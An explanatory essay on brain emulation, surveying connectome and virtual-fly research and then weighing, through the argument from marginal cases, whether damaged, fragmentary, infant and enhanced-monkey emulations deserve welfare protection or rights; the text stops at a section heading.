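# Protecting partial, damaged, infant and animal-human brain emulations: welfare rules, rights and the cases between them

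## What brain emulations are and how minds are protected now

A brain emulation is a computer model that aims to reproduce a particular brain's components and internal causal dynamics, not only its outward behaviour. Nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of any animal's brain, and a human one is probably decades off. If such models can have experiences, the people who build and run them will need rules on how they may treat them. Societies already have two very different sets of rules for minds. Animals mostly get welfare rules, which limit suffering but let people own, use and kill them, while people get rights. A good emulation of a healthy adult human would plausibly fall under the rules for people, and an emulated mouse under the rules for mice. The harder cases fall in between: working pieces of a human brain, badly damaged copies of a whole one, emulated infants, and emulated animals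 with human-like abilities added.

### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the many steps needed to make an emulation. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons with electrodes or fluorescent markers. The scan comes after death and destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one section to the next, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

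Modellers turn the map into a program that uses equations to represent neurons and their connections. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the map, or connectome, gives the number of contacts between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to take those from recordings, or guess. Finally, they test the program by comparing its activity with recordings they did not use to build it, or by connecting it to a virtual or robotic body and seeing whether it behaves like the original animal.

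Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulations from simulations, following a 2008 roadmap for the field by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. An emulation of the writer would find the memory trace or report that there was none.

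The companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a modest minimum for counting as an emulation: roughly all the brain's neurons, an accurate map of its synapses (the contacts between neurons), a variety of cell types, neurons modelled at least as single points, and a clock fast enough to follow their firing. The minimum does not include the ability to learn. Whether something counts as an emulation is a separate question from its fidelity, which is how closely and at what level of detail it matches the brain it came from. Nobody yet knows which details a faithful copy needs. Neurons and wiring might be enough, or it might also need hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemistry of individual synapses.

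### Where the work stands

Most of the present state of the field comes down to size. Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, about ten times over |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing and proofreading under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain |
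| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |

In September 2026 a team from Google and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's (HHMI) Janelia Research Campus published the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, first announced eleven months earlier in HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). The map has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The count is higher than the one in the table because this map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, through which the brain controls the body.

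None of this is close to a human brain. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to proofread than a fish larva's. Recording neural activity lags even further behind. Nobody has recorded every neuron of any animal at once; the best efforts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of a worm. Researchers can spend years imaging dead tissue but can only record a brain while it is alive, so they expect to map large brains long before they can record their activity. To make up for the missing recordings, anyone building a human emulation would have to infer how billions of neurons behave.

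Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote the 2025 report, is a researcher at the Allen Institute. In May 2026, the institute estimated that full fly and zebrafish emulations were three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away. Bradley and Saad (2025) are more cautious in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They think detailed human emulations may not be feasible for decades "if ever", though they add that AI could speed up the research.

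The field's most famous claim is also about the fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, cleaning itself and eating, with neural activity shown beside it. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest.

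Eon combined models that other groups had published. The brain is a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering and another co-author of the 2025 report. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The program activates the matching taste neurons when the virtual fly touches sugar, and touch neurons in the antennae when dust settles on it. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom", and passes these to a virtual body with 87 joints. The body moves, which changes its sensory input, and the cycle repeats.

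Eon says that "internal state, plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing". Without plasticity, the capacity of connections to change with experience, the emulated fly cannot learn anything. It also cannot get hungry in a way that changes its behavior, whereas a real fly reacts to sugar differently before and after a meal.

Outside critics went further. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the body model could already walk and groom, and the brain model only controlled when it did so. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into steps, and Eon's model had none of them. If a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) replaced the brain model, the video would look much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues more generally that a capable body can hide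 the flaws of a bad brain model, so the only real test is whether the activity inside the model matches the animal's.

In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked. The paper's reviewers welcomed its warning but wanted controls, such as a random network in place of the worm model. One noted that worm circuits do produce rhythms, which walking needs, so the result may not be meaningless. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy". It is best seen as a useful link between a brain model and a body model.

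Within a week of the male fly map's release, hobbyists were connecting it to video games. *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (Gil, 2026) describes one programmer who was training a simulated fly brain to play the shooting game Doom. Whenever the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine cells as reinforcement. Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that these virtual brains are not conscious, and he is very likely right. But the hobbyists did not need a laboratory. Once a map is public, anyone with a computer can run some version of it, copy it, stimulate it and switch it off.

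### Why a healthy human emulation would probably not come first

Animals will almost certainly be emulated before people. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this order because emulating a worm, fish or fly would let researchers learn cheaply which biological details matter, and success would help justify the enormous cost of emulating a mammal. Some also hope that virtual laboratory animals could replace living ones in research, which is a reason to emulate animals in large numbers, and not only as a step toward emulating people.

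Emulations of brain parts will probably come before emulations of whole brains, too. Existing mouse models cover single regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, and researchers have mapped only a tiny piece of human brain tissue at this resolution. Groups that want to study vision or movement don't need to wait for a whole-brain emulation.

The fly work suggests that modellers can copy a brain's wiring before they can copy the way that wiring changes. If so, a first human emulation might respond to the world but be unable to form new memories. Early scans may also be poor. Sandberg, a philosopher who used to build neural simulations, says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that they might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of".

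Bradley and Saad imagine a company that emulates flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, then builds a human emulation called Emma from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is so disordered that she can hardly be said to have beliefs. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she resembles a person dreaming or in psychosis, and plausibly has emotions and sensory experiences. Coherent thought takes about another million years. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and averaging brains is an odd method. But the general pattern is believable, because engineers who debug a mind by trial and error will run a great many broken versions before a sound one. Some of those versions may be too broken to feel anything, but the ones that can feel are the difficult cases.

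### Moral status and two kinds of protection

*The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally, at least to some degree, for its own sake. If a dog has moral status, there is a reason not to hurt it for the dog's sake, whatever its owner thinks. An earlier version of the entry defined moral status so that a being that has it can itself be wronged. Some philosophers allow for degrees of moral status, with "full moral status" at the top. Adults without cognitive disabilities are the standard example of full status.

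Arguments about how much moral status a being has focus mainly on sentience and personhood. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain or comfort. Personhood, as ethicists use the word, is a set of more demanding capacities, including self-awareness and planning, that many of them think give a being full moral status. Legal personhood is a separate status that the law confers, including on companies.

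A welfare code limits a being's suffering and requires that it be cared for, but allows people to own it, use it and sometimes kill it for others' benefit. Laws on laboratory animals are a familiar example. A rights regime, modelled on human rights law, gives a being claims, such as to life and liberty, that normally hold even when overriding them would benefit others. Some writers instead want a sliding scale, on which status or protection rises by degrees.

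Any such protection for emulations makes sense only if some of them can have experiences. Gizmodo reports that the neuroscientists Karl Friston and Anil Seth doubt that simulating a brain would produce any. If no emulation can have experiences, there is nobody to protect and no need to decide where to draw the line between welfare rules and rights.

### Pain, deletion, copying and ownership

Under a welfare code, a researcher who wants to test a drug on an emulation in pain needs a good enough reason and must cause as little suffering as the study allows. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which an experimenter should treat an emulated mouse as though it had the mental properties of a real one. Pinching its simulated tail would then be as cruel as pinching a real tail. He also points to remedies unavailable to vets,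 such as virtual painkillers or a model without pain systems. Under a rights regime, the subject must also consent, or, if it cannot, someone must decide on its behalf and in its interest. Even consent may not be enough. Sandberg asks whether a human emulation could volunteer for an agonising or lethal experiment if a backup would replace it, and notes that present norms on self-experimentation forbid this.

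Welfare codes and rights regimes differ sharply on deletion. A welfare code lets a laboratory kill an animal when a study ends, provided it does so humanely. Stopping a program instantly would easily meet that condition, so a welfare code offers almost no grounds for objecting to an emulation's deletion. Under a rights regime, deletion counts as killing, at least if no copy survives. If a copy does survive, the case is less clear. Sandberg speaks of "partial deaths", in which an emulation loses only the memories it has formed since its last backup. He is unsure whether researchers could pause a damaged emulation and store it while they tried to make a better one.

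Copying has no close parallel in either body of law. Under a welfare code it resembles breeding, so an owner may make as many copies as they can look after. Under a rights regime each copy would have its own claims, and the law would have to decide who inherits what. Sandberg asks whether a contract or a marriage binds both copies, how to divide property, and how to stop someone from winning an election by duplicating themselves. Copying could still be profitable. Bradley and Saad observe that an emulation would take vastly more computing power to develop than to run, so whoever had made one could sell its services at scale.

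A welfare code takes ownership for granted and regulates what owners do. A rights regime rules out owning the being at all, although whoever owns the computer it runs on could still switch it off, and so would have a great deal of power over it. An emulation that could not manage its own affairs would need a guardian, as a child does. Emma, the emulation in Bradley and Saad's story, has no such protection. A company erases her memory when she misbehaves, rolls her back to her most productive moods and sells special editions of her to armies.

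The gap between welfare rules and rights is wider for emulations than for animals. Animal welfare law restricts the use of animals largely because using them tends to hurt them. An owner who could switch off an emulation's pain and make its death painless could run thousands of copies, keep them in service for their whole existence, and end them when they stopped being useful, without breaching a welfare code.

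### Five test cases

The cases that follow are inventions, for illustration only. No laboratory has made any of them, and real emulations would be messier.

- The fragment is an emulation of some regions of a human brain, without the frontal lobes or the memory systems. It responds to incoming signals much as those regions would in a living head. It cannot plan or remember, and whether it feels anything is an open question.
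- The damaged adult is an emulation of a whole adult human that went wrong. It feels, and it responds to what happens around it, but it cannot form memories or plan ahead. The laboratory has kept the original scan, so it could try again.
- The newborn is an emulation made from the brain of a newborn human. It can feel and react, and for now it has neither language nor plans. It would develop both if someone ran it with suitable care.
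- The ordinary monkey is an emulated macaque. It perceives, feels, learns and remembers as macaques do, without language or long-range planning.
- The enhanced monkey is the same macaque emulation after engineers have given it language and long-range planning. It can say what it wants to be doing next year, and it can object to an experiment.

Sorting the five cases by origin gives a quite different order from sorting them by what they can do. The first three are human and the last two are animals, so a lawyer who extended present rules without much thought might give rights to the human cases and a welfare code to the monkeys. Yet only the enhanced monkey could ask for a lawyer, and the ordinary monkey remembers more than the damaged adult.

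## The argument from marginal cases applied to emulations

Animal ethics already has an argument about pairs like the damaged adult and the ordinary monkey. Infants, people with advanced dementia and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities may reason, plan and speak no better than some animals do. Most people would be horrified by a painful experiment on any of those humans, yet accept one on a macaque. Philosophers call the challenge to justify this difference the argument from marginal cases. They developed it for living creatures, but little in it depends on biology, and several of the usual replies to it are weaker when applied to software.

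### Two versions of the argument

The conditional version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If two beings are alike in every way that matters morally, they have the same moral status.
2. Some humans and some animals are alike in every way that matters morally.
3. So if those humans have a certain status, such as a right not to be killed for research, those animals have it too.

The categorical version adds that those humans do have the status, and concludes that the animals have it.

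Most of the dispute is about the second premise. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) made the argument famous, challenges opponents to name a property that could justify a higher status for all humans and for no animals. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* reconstructs his reasoning, any suitable property that only humans have, such as rationality, is one that some humans lack, and any that all humans have, such as the capacity for pain, is one that most animals have too. Human DNA is an exception, but Singer doesn't think it justifies a higher status. If we met aliens who lived much as we do, their lack of human DNA would be no reason to rank them below us. The same reasoning would apply to a sound human emulation, which also lacks human DNA.

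Versions of the argument go back at least to the third century, when Porphyry used one in a treatise against eating animals. In the eighteenth century the Danish philosopher Laurids Smith used it against people who thought animals could have no rights because they did not understand rights and duties. Smith replied that, if that were so, children would have no rights either.

Singer uses the argument to defend equal consideration of interests, the principle that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. This gives less protection than a rights regime. Singer thinks a being has an interest in staying alive only if it can conceive of itself as existing in the future. A being that cannot may be replaceable, meaning that someone who kills it painlessly can make up for the loss by creating another with an equally good life. The damaged adult cannot plan ahead and may have no idea of its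 own future. If so, under Singer's principle, its pain would count in full, but the laboratory might be free to delete it and start another. Tom Regan, who defended the argument in a 1979 paper, went further and held that animals have rights.

Narveson (1977), an opponent of the argument, gave it its name in a review of books by Singer and Regan. He suggested that egoism could explain why our attitudes to infants and impaired adults differ from our attitudes to animals. An egoist can say that people love their children and know they may become senile themselves, so they have selfish reasons to protect infants and impaired adults but not cows. This would carry over to some emulations. Anyone planning to have their brain scanned would want strict rules protecting copies that go wrong, but would have no such reason to protect a macaque emulation, because nobody expects to become one. But the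 protection would depend on how many people were planning a scan, which seems a poor basis for a right.

Someone who is certain that the macaque has no right to life can also accept both premises of the conditional version and infer that the human has no such right either. R. G. Frey, a utilitarian critic of animal rights, accepted this. Philosophers who draw this conclusion often soften it by pointing out that it affects few humans, since infants will become rational and people with dementia once had wishes that may still count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people will accept the conclusion even for the remaining humans, because a severely disabled infant can feel pain.

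Equal treatment could also fall between how we now treat animals and how we now treat severely disabled humans. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks it should, with our beliefs about animals changing more than our beliefs about disabled humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* gives his reason for not raising animals to the status humans now have. Some infants are born with anencephaly, meaning most of the brain is missing, and are never conscious. If killing such an infant is seriously wrong, then so is killing an animal with no capacity for consciousness, and McMahan finds that conclusion unacceptable. Lowering severely disabled people to the status animals now have is at least as hard to accept, since it would expose them to any research the law allows on comparable animals.

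### The damaged adult and the ordinary monkey

Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment on a brain emulation that will hurt it badly for an hour and end with its deletion. For living subjects, the rules depend on species. Researchers may use primates if the work could contribute significantly to human health and they keep harm to a minimum. They may not enrol a cognitively disabled person in potentially harmful research unless that person is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and a legal representative consents. This holds even if the person understands the study no better than a primate would. If the laboratory extended these rules to emulations, it could run the experiment on an emulated monkey but not on an emulation of a brain-damaged adult.

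An ordinary monkey has a better memory than the damaged adult, so suppose that this monkey emulation has the same fault as the adult. Both feel pain and comfort equally strongly and respond to a soothing voice, but neither can form memories or plan ahead. What could justify rights for one and a welfare code for the other? Language, planning and moral responsibility cannot justify the difference, because the damaged adult has none of them.

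It is hard to be sure that a living human and a living animal have matching mental capacities. Eva Kittay, a philosopher who has written about her own severely disabled daughter, sees no reason to assume that any human entirely lacks the relevant capacities. McMahan replies that some very probably do, because a brain that develops gradually can stop developing at any stage. Engineers who could emulate both brains might be able to adjust them until they matched, so a matched pair is less hypothetical for emulations than for living subjects.

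The philosophical debate mostly concerns people whose disabilities date from birth or early childhood, whereas the donor of the damaged adult brain could once remember and plan. If the emulation is the donor, surviving in a terrible condition, it may keep the donor's rights, as a person with dementia does. If it is a new being created when the program started, it has never had those abilities and has no earlier rights to keep. The second view is more plausible because the laboratory could run the stored scan twice, and two separate emulations could not both be the same individual as the donor. The donor's past is therefore a weak basis for defending unequal treatment.

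### Is software copied from a human human?

The simplest defence is that the damaged adult is human and the monkey isn't. Biologists define species in several ways, mostly by interbreeding or common descent, and a program doesn't meet any of these definitions. It has no cells or genome, and it cannot have children with a human. It comes from a human only in the loose sense that a plaster cast of a person's face does.

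Some defenders of species membership, such as Grau (2010) in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao’s Genetic Account*, appeal to the everyday idea of a human being, which need not match any scientific definition. This idea is more promising for emulations than a biological one, since a widow who hears her husband's voice from a speaker may well insist that he is a human being. But philosophers who put most weight on the everyday idea tend to tie it to the body. Stephen Mulhall holds that severely disabled people are our fellow creatures because their embodiment places them in a shared human life, and that their disabilities are among "the shocks and ills to which all human flesh and blood is heir", which do not include software faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that such views leave it unclear whether human-like products of synthetic biology would count, and emulations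 are an even stranger case.

The damaged adult could still have rights even if it is not human. Grau treats being human as sufficient but not necessary for a basic moral status, so an animal, an alien or a machine could qualify in some other way. But the damaged adult has no other qualification that the monkey lacks.

We could stretch the word "human" to cover the emulation, but we would need a reason, and the only obvious ones are its mental life and its origin. Its mental life may be human in character, but by stipulation it is no richer than the monkey's in any capacity that people usually cite. The data came from a human brain, but it is hard to see why that should decide whom we may hurt. Sandberg's principle of analogy for virtual animals relies on the mental properties that an emulation may share with the original, not on its origin.

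### Membership of a rational kind

Carl Cohen, a prominent opponent of animal rights, argued that humans are the kind of being that can act morally, and that every member of the kind has rights, including those who cannot act morally. In T. M. Scanlon's more careful version, we owe justification for our actions at least to beings "of a kind that is normally capable" of holding attitudes for reasons.

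Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen’s ‘Kind’ Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, objects that by Cohen's reasoning a student could fail every test and still pass the class because the other students were passing. Defenders reply that they are appealing to a norm for humans, not an average. The philosopher Tibor Machan compares an impaired human to a broken chair, which is still a chair although nobody can sit on it. On this view, rationality would remain the norm for humans even if every living human lost it.

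Whatever its merits for humans, the view that rights depend on a being's kind needs a norm for each kind, and it is unclear what would supply one for emulations. An average would not work, because if most early human emulations were faulty, as in Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, the typical one would be confused and helpless. The norm could instead come from the purpose of the design. A laboratory that tried to copy a healthy adult and failed would then have produced a broken member of a rational kind. But if another laboratory wanted a test subject with no memory or plans and deliberately wrote exactly the same program, its product would be working as intended. Two identical emulations, in identical pain, would have different rights because their makers had different plans. Worse, a company could avoid the rights regime by listing the impairments in the design specification.

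It might be better to say that every emulation belongs to the same kind as the brain it came from. This prevents anyone from using the specification to choose an emulation's kind, but it makes the kind depend on the source of the data again.

Tying status to what is normal for a species also creates a problem for individuals that exceed the norm. James Rachels, a defender of animals, objected that on this view a chimpanzee that learned to read and write should still not go to university. The enhanced monkey would be in the same position. Defenders of kind membership can avoid this result by treating membership as one of several routes to full status, so that the enhanced monkey qualifies through its own abilities. They still have to explain why the damaged adult should qualify because of abilities that other members of its kind have.

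### Liao's physical basis for moral agency

In *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, Liao (2008) tries to include all human beings as rightholders without favouring the species. He argues that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes that underlie the ability to act morally. These genes must be active and working together, but the being need not be a moral agent or have any prospect of becoming one. Liao allows that a non-organic being with something "functionally similar" would also qualify, so the account doesn't rule out emulations from the start.

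It is unclear what would count as functionally similar in an emulation. Genes guide the growth of an embryo's brain, but an adult emulation has no such guide because the modellers copy a finished brain. If the physical basis has to be a set of instructions for development, even a healthy adult emulation may lack it. It would then have rights only if it were actually a moral agent, which the damaged adult could not be.

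The physical basis could instead be the finished machinery that normally produces moral agency. The damaged adult may have much of that machinery, so the details of the fault matter a great deal. Liao distinguishes a defect in the basis from one that merely stops the basis from having its normal effect. Grau attacks this distinction with a story about a disabled child, Betsy. Her doctors first report that the relevant genes are intact and that something else has permanently blocked her moral agency. Months later they find that they mixed up the test results and that Betsy lacks one of the genes. This correction removes the reason for thinking she has rights, even though she feels and thinks exactly as she did before it.

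An emulation laboratory could face this regularly. Technicians might first trace the damaged adult's condition to a wrong setting that disables intact frontal circuits, then discover that the file never contained those circuits. The emulation suffers equally and cannot plan in either case. Liao could add that the basis for moral agency is only one sufficient condition for rights, so Betsy might qualify on other grounds. As Grau points out, any rights she had would then rest on those other grounds, and the monkey might meet them too.

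Grau (2010) also imagines a lawnmower fitted with the hardware and software for moral agency, all permanently disabled by damage. It would never feel anything, yet on Liao's account it would have higher moral status than a great ape. A crashed human emulation that has no experiences, compared with a monkey emulation that does, would be much the same case. Liao (2012), in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, maintains that Grau's objections don't undermine the account. Still, the lawnmower seems a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the account to emulations, where disabled machinery without a mind would be common.

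### Could it have been a person?

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, suggests that it matters what a being could have been. In his view, persons, who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational, count for more than other beings. He tentatively adds that "modal persons", who are not persons and cannot become persons but could have been, also count for more. A man whose brain injury in infancy left him severely disabled could have been a person, while a macaque supposedly could not, so the man's pain would count for more than similar pain in the macaque.

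DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, doubts that the missed possibility of being a person can raise an individual's moral status. A football kicker who narrowly misses may feel more regret than one who misses widely, but neither scores any points. DeGrazia also compares two infants who will never be conscious, one because of an accident in the womb and the other because of its genes. If an individual could not have existed with different genes, only the first infant could have been a person. Kagan's view would then give that infant a higher status, even though neither will ever experience anything.

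The same problem arises for the damaged adult. Its status would depend on whether this particular emulation could have turned out well. The laboratory has a good scan, but using it again would produce a second emulation. The damaged one probably could have turned out well if a technician botched the build by mistyping a single setting, but perhaps not if the builders left out so much that a correct version would have been a different program altogether. This is a question about identity that engineers could not settle by examining the code.

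Suppose the laboratory could use the stored scan to repair the damaged adult. The adult could then still become a person, so it would fall outside Kagan's category of modal persons, which covers only beings that have lost that chance. Wiping the scan would make the adult a modal person and so raise its status. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan finds a similar oddity in Kagan's treatment of infants, since an anencephalic infant is a modal person and a healthy newborn is not. McMahan argues that a chance of still becoming a person should matter at least as much as a lost chance, and that the category should include beings with either.

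However, a broader account of the potential to become a person also includes animals. McMahan imagines inserting genes into a dog so that its brain grows and, over several years, it becomes a person. DeGrazia argues that it would still be the same dog, just as each of us is the same individual as a newborn who was not yet a person. Once such a procedure existed, ordinary dogs would be beings that could become persons. If engineers can make the enhanced monkey, they already have such a procedure for monkeys, so the ordinary monkey could become a person too.

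Kagan's partial answer is that some beings come closer to being persons than others. The damaged adult might need only a small repair to become one, while the monkey might need a major extension. McMahan considers a related distinction between a being's own potential and potential that depends on outside additions, but thinks it is only a matter of degree. The distinction looks even weaker in software, because both emulations would need new code from outside. At most, then, the damaged adult is closer to being a person than the monkey is, and that difference shrinks as engineers get better at enhancing monkeys. It could support giving the damaged adult's interests somewhat more weight, but hardly the jump from a welfare code to a rights regime.

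### Families, keepers and makers

Kittay thinks it is a mistake to search for a special property that confers moral standing. She thinks people with severe disabilities have that standing partly through relationships, as somebody's child and as people who can love and be loved. Elizabeth Anderson, a political philosopher, similarly argues that what we owe a creature depends on its place in a society as well as on its own capacities. Scanlon argues that our tie to anyone "of human born" gives us reason to treat that being as one of us, and that a trustee can speak for those who cannot speak for themselves.

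Nobody gave birth to the damaged adult emulation, but it may have people who love it, such as the donor's husband or children, and they would make natural trustees. An emulation from an anonymous donor would have no family, and neither would Emma, whose makers averaged thousands of brains. The monkey may have a keeper who has looked after it for years. Some monkeys would therefore have a better claim than some human emulations if we judged by actual relationships.

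Critics of the view that moral status depends on relationships object that an orphan should not lose that status when the last relative dies. Copying strengthens this objection. Suppose the family takes one copy of a damaged adult emulation home and the laboratory keeps another for experiments. The two are identical and suffer identically, but only one has a family to object on its behalf. The laboratory could also keep its copies away from visitors so that no relationship ever formed. A bond with the family is a good reason for the family to care for its copy and for others to respect that care, but it doesn't explain why the laboratory may torment the other copy.

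McMahan raises a different problem for the tie of birth. Intelligent Martians would have no such tie to severely disabled humans, so it would give them no reason to treat those humans as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this has no practical importance at present. It would matter in practice if healthy emulations of humans ran laboratories, since they would not be born of humans either.

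Even after copying, an emulation still has a relationship with whoever made it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that people who create a being with human-like feelings and intelligence owe it more than they owe a human stranger. They compare this to a parent's duty to a child and, where the maker controls the being's whole world, to a god's duty to its creatures. Their claim concerns beings with the full human range of abilities. But if making something that can suffer brings special duties, the laboratory has those duties to both of its emulations and cannot use them to justify favouring the human one.

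### No relevant difference

Schwitzgebel and Garza's main argument is a general form of this challenge. If one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Some possible artificial beings do not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they deserve similar consideration. They add that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant. A body or a computer chip matters only through its effect on what a being thinks and feels or on how that being relates to others.

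They support this by imagining a person whose brain parts wear out one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial part that plays the same role in the person's mind. No single replacement takes away the person's rights, so the wholly artificial person at the end still has them. The argument assumes that the replacements preserve consciousness, which some philosophers deny.

Schwitzgebel and Garza take ordinary humans as their standard and set marginal cases aside. But we can run the same thought experiment on a living patient who feels and responds but cannot form memories or plan. Such a patient has rights now. After the last replacement operation, the patient would be artificial but have the same mind and family, and it is hard to say which operation would have removed those rights. The damaged adult emulation has the same sort of mind, although it came from a failed copy instead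 of a series of operations. It should also have rights if they depend on the patient's present mind, but it may not if they depend on the patient's past or family.

The same steps turn a living macaque with a similar loss of memory into the monkey emulation, which keeps whatever protection the living macaque deserved. Moving both minds into software does not change the difference in what they are owed. A good reason to protect the living patient and not the living macaque therefore still applies to the emulations, provided that it does not depend on flesh, birth or species. The replies from kind, physical basis, lost possibility and relationship were attempts to find such a reason, but none gives a stable reason to grant the damaged adult rights and the monkey only a welfare code. The remaining options are to raise the monkey's protection, lower the damaged adult's, or give both some protection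 in between.

A defender of unequal treatment could reject the whole procedure. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas, for example, say we are more certain that all humans are equal, and rank above other animals, than we are of any argument to the contrary. This reply is reasonable for disabled people, where the conviction is strong and a mistake would do terrible harm. It is much weaker for the damaged adult emulation, because few people have firm convictions about such emulations, and those who do probably disagree.

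### The objection from disability scholars

Many disability scholars object to the comparison on which the argument rests. Philosophers such as Licia Carlson and Kittay find it offensive and unnecessary to compare disabled people with animals. Other philosophers usually answer that they are discussing an imaginary group whose capacities they have fixed by definition. Kittay and Sophia Wong reply that readers will still apply the words to real people, who will be hurt. The argument may also get the facts wrong, because observers often underestimate people who do not speak. Relatives and professionals report noticing more of a person's wishes and moods the longer they spend with that person.

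Rivera (2025) objects to the word "marginal" because it depends on ranking people by cognitive ability and placing those with disabilities at the bottom. In Rivera's view, Singer's argument contains this ableist bias and presents disability as a misfortune. The advocacy group Animal Ethics also calls the name misleading. It prefers "the argument from species overlap", the title of its own article, which refers only to the overlap between the capacities of humans and other animals.

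A better name would not meet Rivera's objection, because the comparison would still rank minds by what they can do. But the objection does not show that animals may be treated badly, and the argument's first premise involves no ranking. It is only that there must be a reason for treating similar beings differently. Singer and Regan wanted to raise the protection of animals without lowering anyone else's. Rivera and the others show that the comparison can do damage whatever the intention behind it, particularly where people with disabilities already have to defend their place in the world.

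The replacement story suggests that philosophers cannot keep living people out of the argument for long, even if they compare only emulations, such as the damaged adult and the monkey. Suppose a court gave the damaged adult only a welfare code because it could not remember or plan. A hospital patient with the same losses would fit the same description, and the patient's lawyer would have to explain why the ruling did not apply. The lawyer could say that the patient, unlike the emulation, was born human. That might well succeed in court, but it would rest the patient's rights on birth and species, the very grounds that the argument from marginal cases questions. A court that wanted to keep disabled people out of danger would do better to give another reason for its ruling, or to protect the damaged adult as well.

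## Which property could separate welfare protection from rights

To give the damaged adult rights and the ordinary monkey only a welfare code, or the reverse, a court would have to name a property that one has and the other lacks. Since 2013, an American advocacy group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, has raised a similar question by petitioning for habeas corpus on behalf of captive chimpanzees and elephants. Habeas corpus lets a court make a jailer justify holding a prisoner. Welfare laws already cover the animals, but the group wants them to have a right to bodily liberty, so judges have had to say what a being needs to have that right. Most of the candidate properties for emulations come from the judges' answers and those of philosophers.

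### Human origin

An emulation meets this criterion if it was made from a scan of a human brain. Nobody seems to have defended exactly that rule. The closest view is that of New York's highest court, which in 2022 rejected a habeas corpus petition for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, Chief Judge DiFiore wrote that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans". The great advantage of such a rule is that no human has to pass a test, so a baby or a man in a coma qualifies as easily as a professor. DiFiore warned that letting judges interpret the science of who deserves liberty would have "perilous implications", and the history of ranking people by ability makes that a serious concern.

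Applied to emulations, the rule gives rights to the fragment, the damaged adult and the newborn, and protects both monkeys under a welfare code. Giving the fragment rights is awkward because it may feel nothing, and the rule would also give rights to a simulated sliver of human visual cortex.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that two minds that work alike and feel alike have equal moral status, however each was made. This principle counts against this criterion, but it does not show that the damaged adult and the ordinary monkey have equal moral status, because their minds differ.

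### Fidelity above some level

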